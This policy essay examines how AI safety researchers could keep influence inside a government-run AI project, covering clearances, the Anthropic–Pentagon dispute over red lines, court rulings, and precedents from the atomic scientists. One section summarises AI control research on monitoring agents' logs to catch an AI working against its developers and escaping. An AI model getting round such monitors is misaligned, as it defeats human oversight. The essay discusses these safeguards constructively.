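The cheapest preparation is to get safety staff cleared early. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, which is small compared with losing a safety team for nine months. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US government mandate security clearance* (2025) gave a 40% chance that the government would require clearances for the research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. If it does, anyone who hasn't already applied will have to join the same queue as everyone else.

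But people can't apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor them. OpenAI has such work, and its job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that gets employees the clearances they need. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises that its engineers will help the government "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted these researchers to track how the government used its models. A laboratory that refuses all military work will struggle to get its safety team cleared, so the most cautious company could have the fewest cleared researchers when a state takeover begins.

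Contractors' clearances also expire after more than two years without access to classified information, so early clearance works best for people who do a small amount of classified work every year. Agencies sometimes take weeks or months to accept each other's clearances. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps, which could supply outside reviewers. Experts from companies, universities and nonprofits would get clearances in advance, train together and serve briefly in a crisis. A government project would need reviewers all the time, but corps members could serve in rotation. One obstacle is a rule that permanently forbids former government staff to represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on. A small nonprofit might hesitate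 to lend its best evaluator for six months if she could never again represent it before the government on that model.

Foreign researchers need a different plan because filing paperwork early will not get them cleared. The NSPM-11 memorandum, which Trump signed a week before the Anthropic order, directs security agencies to offer AI companies help vetting staff. Just Security proposes basing vetting on what each person can access: light checks for most employees, closer checks for those who test unreleased models, and the strictest for the few who can move weights or switch off a model's safeguards. This could keep many foreign researchers at work as long as the models stay unclassified. If the project classifies the models, foreign safety staff could still develop methods on older ones and pass those methods to cleared colleagues.

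Researchers could also negotiate for guaranteed computing power and access to every new model, but promises alone give little protection. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. A share written into the project's founding statute would be harder to take away, especially if the auditors had to report each quarter what the safety team had received.

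Hastings-Woodhouse would keep auditors and risk monitors separate from the people building the AI. The separation should cover decisions about money and promotion. If the head of training sets the safety director's budget, the director will know which findings are unwelcome, so it would be better for the board to set that budget.

### Ten people on the inside

Suppose none of this happens, and the project keeps only a handful of people who worry about misaligned AI. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, considers this situation at an AI company. He imagines a developer that is in a great hurry and occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do.

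He thinks the ten should pursue the same aims as a responsible company. They should collect concrete evidence of danger, make it harder for the AI to escape or do serious damage, and work towards a model that people could reasonably trust with further research. But they have almost no political capital, so whatever they do must take few resources and be easy for others to live with. The company will remove any safety measure that makes someone else's job harder, and it will keep the ten only as long as that is easier than firing them.

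Shlegeris therefore favours control research, which looks for ways to limit the harm an AI can do even if it is working against its developers. With many of these techniques, one team can do the complicated work. For example, the ten could use software to check the company's AI agents' overnight logs and flag anything suspicious in the morning, without asking any engineer to work differently.

He imagines the ten getting 3% of the company's computing power, which readers of the essay thought was far too generous. One pointed out that ten out of 1,000 researchers would get 1% if everyone had an equal share, and that a team whose work the company doesn't value would get less, perhaps 0.3%. At a company spending $10 billion a year on computing, 3% is $300 million and 0.3% is $30 million. The same reader thought the ten could still do useful work with 0.3%, which makes the disagreement less important.

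His main objection was that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. Even with a harmless monitoring tool, someone has to explain how the systems fit together, fix whatever the tool breaks and grant access to the records. He accepted after-the-fact monitoring as a likely exception, particularly if the company also found the analysis useful. Shlegeris's plan looks weaker after this exchange, but there is still at least one thing the ten could do.

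One reader worried that companies would stop information flowing between teams, so safety staff would have to persuade someone on every risky team to do the checking for them. In a government project, dividing the work into classified compartments would make that separation a legal duty. If safety advocates can get only one concession before a government takeover, the right for one small team to read AI agents' records in every compartment may be worth more than a larger share of the computing power.

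Shlegeris also wants people elsewhere to do research that the ten can use. He suggests that when one irresponsible developer is far ahead, more careful companies should perhaps prioritize safety work the leader could adopt. A single government project is an extreme version of this. Secrecy makes helping harder because the insiders may not be able to describe their models or say what they need, but they can still read public papers. Outside researchers could help most by publishing working code, testing it on several kinds of model and writing instructions for a reader who can't ask questions.

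### When a threat to leave works

Ten safety researchers have little leverage if they threaten to resign on their own. If the ten most worried of a project's 300 key researchers leave, it loses about 3% of its labour and most of its internal critics. But if 150 say they will leave unless those ten get access to the project's records, its leaders have a serious problem. The people building the models are usually the hardest to lose, so safety staff need allies among them.

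A threat to quit is also more credible when staff have somewhere else to work. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him within days. After a merger there would be no rival American laboratory to join, and working for a foreign one might be illegal. A reader of Shlegeris's essay suggested that automation might also let a small trusted group do the research without most of its colleagues. Staff therefore have the most leverage before the merger, when the project still needs them to sign up. They could agree on a few conditions, such as access to records and a budget set by the board, and collectively refuse to join unless those conditions are met.

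The employees who protested in 2026 had less leverage and less time. In late February, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that asked their leaders to refuse the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

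OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement late on 27 February, about a day after the letter appeared. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), Altman said the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. The letter may have made it harder for him to sign without such limits, but he had publicly endorsed them before the deal, so it is hard to know how much difference the staff made.

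The letter kept gaining signatures after the decision. By 10 March it had nearly 900, and employees of both companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Similar letters circulated at Amazon and Microsoft. Even so, HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes rival laboratories pursuing or expanding defence deals at the same time. The signatories had asked their employers to refuse but hadn't collectively threatened to leave.

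Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She thought surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation deserved more deliberation, according to QOSHE's *Top OpenAI executive departs post over Pentagon deal* (2026). Her resignation got the issue into the news, but OpenAI kept the agreement.

An earlier protest, in 2018, was more successful. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon could find another supplier, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. For a few years, staff pressure can change what one company sells, but it is much less likely to change what a government does, particularly once the government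 runs the only project.

Resigning from a secret project may not even attract public attention. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Security officials made him keep his reasons from his colleagues, and the project continued.

### The atomic scientists

People who hope to influence a government project from within often point to the scientists who built the atomic bomb. These scientists were famous and hard to replace, and several officially advised the President's administration. The table lists their main attempts to exert influence, including one scientist's attempt to remain an adviser.

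| Episode | What the scientists asked | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | A public demonstration of the bomb before any attack on Japan | President Truman, on the advice of a committee under War Secretary Stimson | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August |
| Szilard petition, July 1945 | No use of the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused | Truman, who never saw the petition | The same |
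| Campaign against the May–Johnson bill, 1945–46 | Civilian control of atomic energy and less secrecy | Congress and Truman | A different law created a civilian commission but kept strict secrecy |
| Advice on the hydrogen bomb, October 1949 | No crash programme to build it | Truman | He ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and the first test followed in 1952 |
| Oppenheimer's security hearing, 1954 | To keep his clearance | The Atomic Energy Commission, by four votes to one | He lost his access to secrets and his role as an adviser |

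The two wartime appeals came too late and had to go through people who disagreed with them. James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago finished their report on 11 June 1945, ten days after Stimson's Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. The committee then consulted its panel of four physicists, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the panel had no vote and that the government had set it up partly to appease worried scientists. She would therefore make experts full members of the AGI project's board. But a vote might not have saved Franck's proposal, because the four physicists opposed it.

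Compartmentalization hindered Szilard's petition. He and 69 others signed it in Chicago, but Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos, where scientists were building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August, after the orders for the attack had gone out.

The scientists did much better a few months later, when the war was over and Congress was making the decision. The War Department had drafted the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run atomic energy and sent people to prison for up to ten years for breaking security rules. Oppenheimer at first supported it, but younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos travelled to Washington, formed a federation and explained the bomb to senators and journalists. Truman withdrew his support, and Congress passed Senator Brien McMahon's alternative in 1946.

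Even this victory was partial, because the scientists had changed who ran the programme more than what it did. The new law gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee and made some disclosures punishable by death, and the civilian commission went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of insider influence, because the scientists who opposed it had both official standing and access to secrets. They sat on the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which was the official scientific adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission. All eight members who attended the October meeting opposed a crash programme, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and Truman went ahead because he was reluctant to let it build a hydrogen bomb first. His fear was reasonable, since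 the Soviet programme was under way whatever the United States did. A President who believes that China is close to AGI might likewise overrule a unanimous safety team.

Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb became one of the charges against him four years later. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had wanted the crash programme, was by then the commission's chairman. The commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance on 29 June 1954, a day before it would have expired anyway, so the main effect was to disgrace him and warn others. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

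Oppenheimer's case shows the risk in clearing safety staff early. A clearance gives a researcher access to the work, but it also lets the government remove her by revoking it, without having to argue about whether she is right. A statute could give that decision for safety staff to a panel outside the project and require a quick hearing. This protection would be modest, but Oppenheimer had no independent panel, and his accusers also controlled his final appeal.

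Government insiders have also had recent reasons for caution. Curlee (2026) writes in *The Censorship Machine* that the Trump administration has driven thousands of national security professionals out of their jobs since January 2025, and that public retaliation has led others to stay silent. Safety researchers who joined a government project would become part of that national security workforce.

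### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The most recent test is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023, under President Biden, to evaluate advanced models and develop standards for them. Its first director left soon after Trump returned to office, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, and also told the center to examine rival countries' AI and oppose foreign regulation of American companies.

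CAISI kept more of the institute's work than its new name suggested. It stayed in the Commerce Department, continued to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and kept working on the dangers of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, which both administrations considered matters of national security. The broader aim of making AI safe for the public was easier to drop because the institute had no founding statute that required it.

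The choice of director showed how exposed CAISI still was. In April 2026, the administration planned to appoint Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but chose Chris Fall instead. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Anthropic was in conflict with the administration at the time, though that doesn't prove the conflict was the reason for the change. The Commerce Department praised Fall's scientific leadership. Still, other researchers might reasonably conclude that having worked at a company the administration is in conflict with could keep them from getting a government safety job.

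CAISI is also one of the government AI teams that the Institute for Law & AI describes as typically small and overextended, and says would probably struggle in a crisis. A fellowship programme described in Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* is trying to move experts into federal offices quickly to address what it calls an urgent shortage. If Ball is right that testing is moving to the intelligence agencies, CAISI could continue to exist while the most important evaluations happen elsewhere. Congress could prevent that by specifying in law which tests CAISI must run and which models it must have access to, including any that the government builds for itself.

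## Refusing certain uses when the customer is the state

A safety team may conclude that a model isn't reliable enough to choose its own targets, but that finding protects people only if someone can refuse the use. A red line is a use or a level of risk that a developer or government commits in advance not to accept. A developer can enforce a red line against an ordinary customer by ending the sale, but a government that wants the model badly enough can blacklist the developer, compel it to deliver, or take it over.

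### Four ways to hold a red line

A developer can write a red line into a contract, build it into the model, or promise it in public, and Congress can write it into law. These options differ mainly in who can later remove the red line.

| Form | Example | Who can remove it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | A clause against using a model for mass surveillance | The two parties together, or the customer by buying elsewhere | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses the model |
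| Technical restriction | A model trained to refuse to help make a biological weapon | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | Usually nobody, if someone has quietly retrained it |
| Public commitment | A company's promise not to build AI for weapons | The company's leaders | Staff and journalists |
| Statute | The US ban on developing biological weapons | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Inspectors, judges and members of Congress, if they can see the work |

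Public commitments are the easiest restrictions to drop. Google abandoned its promise about weapons after seven years, and no one outside Anthropic had a say when it gave up its pledge to pause development. Repealing a statute is harder than undoing any other restriction, but a President's lawyers may read it so narrowly that it forbids little.

Anthropic has used every form of limit except a statute: it trains its model, Claude, to refuse some tasks, publishes its limits, and writes them into its terms of use. With the Pentagon, however, its two most important limits were little more than promises by the customer. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms for military users as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't enforce them technically or read the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national-security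 users, includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

### An ultimatum and a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

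In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and some kinds of surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

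The Pentagon then grew more suspicious after a military operation that used Claude. An Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about Claude's role, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as questioning whether the use was proper. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's own record doesn't explain what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Even so, an official who already distrusted the company could reasonably have wondered what it would do in a future operation.

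Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how Claude could be both too risky for the military to use and so essential that the government had to compel its supply.

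The government never carried out its threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would let a President use the act to remove a restriction from a product. Doing so would go well beyond requiring a company to fill a defence order first.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon would take up to six months to phase Claude out.

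The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day, relying on two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "I think we are very close here". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the military kept using Claude to support American operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Since Anthropic can't see what the military does with Claude, it couldn't have told whether any of that work crossed its limits.

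### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under one of the laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the other law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic therefore remained excluded from the military supply chain, but the much broader boycott never fully took effect.

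| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add something malicious or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add something malicious, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
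| Whether motive matters | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic wins on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands |

Judge Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, so a company that argues openly over contract terms isn't an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but the record contains no discussion of any.

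The Pentagon's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the model doesn't change on its own. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

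The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reaches the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic has "noble intentions", but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the ruling as holding that the act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Katsas noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. In one case, the user was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial version, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

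The difference in wording explains how one designation can be unlawful and the other lawful, but not why the judges disagreed about free speech, since the First Amendment is the same in both courts. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument based on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract. In January, Amodei published a long essay on limits for AI weapons. The Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when he refused the contract term.

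Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk. The private talks stayed polite, and the punishment came a day after Amodei criticised the Pentagon's demand in public. In his memo, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

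Timing can't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The scope of the punishment is better evidence. Hegseth's order forbade even a company that sells boots to the army from buying Claude for its accounts department. That does nothing to make military software more reliable, and the government eventually conceded that he had no legal authority for the order. Retaliation explains it much better than caution does. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed covers only work for the Pentagon, so a dispute over contract terms is a more plausible reason for it. Each court may therefore be roughly right about the measure it reviewed.

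The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is a particular problem for technical red lines. A trained refusal works even if the customer ignores the contract, but under this ruling the training also allows the government to exclude the supplier. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse something, such as help with biological weapons. On the majority's reasoning, all of them seem to meet the definition of a risk, and the Secretary can choose which to exclude. He must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth.

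### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 act didn't authorise the action against Anthropic, so she didn't need to decide the free-speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading, saying that it relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The phrase about manipulation follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress had enemies in mind. The majority replies that people can manipulate something without meaning any harm.

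On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The government answered on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). This claim is hard to accept, since the ruling affects any company that sells the Pentagon a model trained to refuse some requests.

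The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear this one and still rule for the Pentagon. The government may also appeal against Judge Lin's decision, as Axios expected in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the meantime, contractors that rely on Claude for federal work risk breaching their contracts, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

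Anthropic has survived its refusal so far. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. This shows that a developer with many private customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business. It is much weaker evidence on whether Anthropic could have survived Hegseth's original order, which a judge blocked within a month. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and a smaller developer might have given in before any judge ruled.

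### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. Its published account, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, lists three red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. As written, these limits go slightly further than the ones Anthropic asked for.

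OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, and its contract defines its limits largely by pointing to existing law and policy. For example, the model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is a directive that a Secretary can rewrite, and it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a human decision before every strike. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, even if a later Secretary loosens them. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

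OpenAI relies more on technical enforcement than Anthropic did. It runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keeps control of its safety software, and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. If a Pentagon office started feeding Americans' location records into the model, OpenAI might be able to see and block it, whereas Anthropic could have done neither.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public was "just straight up lies". He ran a rival that had just lost the business, so his word alone is weak evidence, but there are better reasons to doubt the safeguards. Safety software may miss surveillance that officials have split into routine-looking tasks. Cleared employees who notice something wrong may commit a crime by describing it to anyone outside.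 If the Pentagon insists that a use is lawful, OpenAI can object or walk away, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI may also be more exposed to the D.C. Circuit's ruling than Anthropic was. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, then running safety software that can block the military's requests seems to count even more clearly. The Pentagon has chosen not to treat OpenAI as a risk, but it could reverse that decision if the two fell out, and OpenAI's negotiators presumably know this.

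The speed of OpenAI's deal also shows how little one company's refusal achieves when others can do the work. Suppose four developers have models good enough for a surveillance programme, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is about 6%. Staff at OpenAI and Google tried to make a joint refusal more likely by asking their employers to hold the same limits as Anthropic, but a statute would bind all four developers at once.

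### Who should decide lawful military use

Hegseth's main argument was about democracy. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the President and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Altman has similarly said he believes elected governments should outrank companies. Nobody elected Amodei to decide what counts as mass surveillance, and voters can't remove him.

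The practical objection is also serious. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and a company may see its willingness to consider exceptions as a concession. But a commander under missile attack shouldn't have to wait for a company executive to answer the phone. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, objects to this kind of uncertainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't reserve control over lawful uses.

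Michael stretched the argument further on television in November. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that the military's supply chain consists of weapons developers. If that were true, Anthropic would be nearly useless as a supplier. But RedState, in an article that is not hostile to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

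Anthropic's defenders can reply that a refusal to sell isn't a veto, just as a gunmaker that won't make landmines doesn't control the army. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon answers that Claude may reach it inside other companies' products, so it has to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor too. Judge Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with that, and in any case the risk wouldn't justify a ban on unrelated business.

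This reply holds only if the government has other suppliers. If one developer were a year ahead of everyone else, its refusal would determine what the military could do, and its chief executive would have the kind of power that Aschenbrenner thinks no company should have. A company's claim to decide alone how the government may use its model therefore weakens as its lead over rivals grows.

Another reply is that the maker of a tool knows best where it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his limits came from Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing military expertise. An aircraft company that refuses to certify a plane for flight above a certain height isn't overruling the air force. The argument is a strong defence of the limit on autonomous weapons, at least until the models improve, but it is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect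 more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that the surveillance would be wrong even if it worked.

For surveillance, the best reply is that a use can be lawful without elected officials having approved it. In practice, the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress has never voted on whether an AI system may assemble a profile of every American from data the government can buy. Congress is elected too, so the Pentagon's argument supports letting Congress decide at least as well as it supports deferring to Hegseth. Some people with military experience also disagree with him. The D.C. Circuit lists former service secretaries and retired senior officers among those who filed briefs for Anthropic.

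The Pentagon seems right that a supplier shouldn't decide case by case, during an operation, whether its product may be used. But it seems wrong to oppose a few fixed limits that both sides know before they sign. Those are much easier to plan around, and a general who dislikes them can buy something else. Still, such limits are a substitute for a decision that Congress hasn't made.

### Which red lines would outlast a takeover

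If the government merged the leading laboratories into a single project under its direction, contract terms restricting its use of AI would immediately lose most of their force. The government would be giving orders to the company that was supposed to hold it to the contract, so a clause against surveillance would amount to a promise by the government to itself. If the project were instead a consortium of private companies, the clause might remain in the contract, but the companies could hardly enforce it by threatening to stop work, since officials would decide when work stopped.

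Public commitments would bind executives who no longer made the decisions, but the commitments might still be of some use as evidence. A senator could cite them and ask why the project was doing something its own builders had called unsafe a year earlier. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, so former executives could keep criticising the project as long as they revealed nothing classified.

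A technical restriction would last longer, because a change of ownership doesn't by itself change what a model refuses to do. Judge Lin's finding that installed models don't change on their own supports this. After a sudden takeover, the old refusals might hold for weeks or months, which could matter if a new director immediately wanted a list of the President's critics. But the government would have the weights and the engineers, so it could train the refusals out or leave them out of the next model. Only divided control of the weights and computing power would prevent this, and that requires a statute.

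A takeover wouldn't by itself weaken a statute, as it would the other three. The ban on biological weapons, for instance, already covers state projects. But a law about which AI services the Pentagon may buy wouldn't cover much once the government built its own, so Congress should prohibit the use itself. Congress should also define mass surveillance, for example as searching bulk data about Americans without a judge's order, because otherwise the Justice Department will define it.

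Even a well-drafted statute can fail, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 did under President George W. Bush. A new law would need people outside the executive who can see what the models are doing, such as judges and opposition members of Congress. It would also work better if the models themselves refused the forbidden uses, because breaking the law would then require someone to retrain a model as well as write a memo justifying the use.

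The annual defence authorisation bill is probably the best vehicle, because Congress passes one every year and Presidents rarely want to block it. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. The same bill could amend the 2018 act so that a restriction a supplier has openly disclosed doesn't count as manipulation. Developers could then keep trained refusals without giving the government a reason to blacklist them, though the Pentagon would still be free not to buy Claude. Until Congress acts, contract terms are worth negotiating, partly because the statute's drafters will need wording that the military has already shown it can work with.

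## Working with security agencies before a takeover

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court this spring, the Commerce Department kept testing the company's models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a government spokesperson saying in May that the testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms. This kind of contact matters for safety because, in a crisis, a few officials may have only days to decide whether to halt a training run, take over a laboratory or leave it alone. They should decide better if they already know what the tests measure, which results are alarming and whom to call.

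Briefing an official about the risks helps only if she is still in government when the crisis comes, is among the people the President consults, and can change the others' minds. If the chances of these are 60%, 40% and 30% (invented numbers), the briefing makes a difference about 7% of the time. That is still enough to justify spending an afternoon on it, but it is probably better to brief many people in several agencies than to cultivate one.

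### What passes between laboratories and agencies

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the main channel. (The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, this autumn.) It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release and do research with the developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, because testers learn little about whether a model can write malware if it refuses to. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

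The agreements also allow classified testing, which is necessary when the correct answers are secret. A tester can't judge a model's advice on weapons design unless she knows how the weapon works. But a developer may learn that its model is dangerous without learning which answers were the problem.

Joint work on nuclear risk shows how an agency can help a company improve its safeguards without revealing secrets. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tested whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff could lawfully see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.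 In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests.

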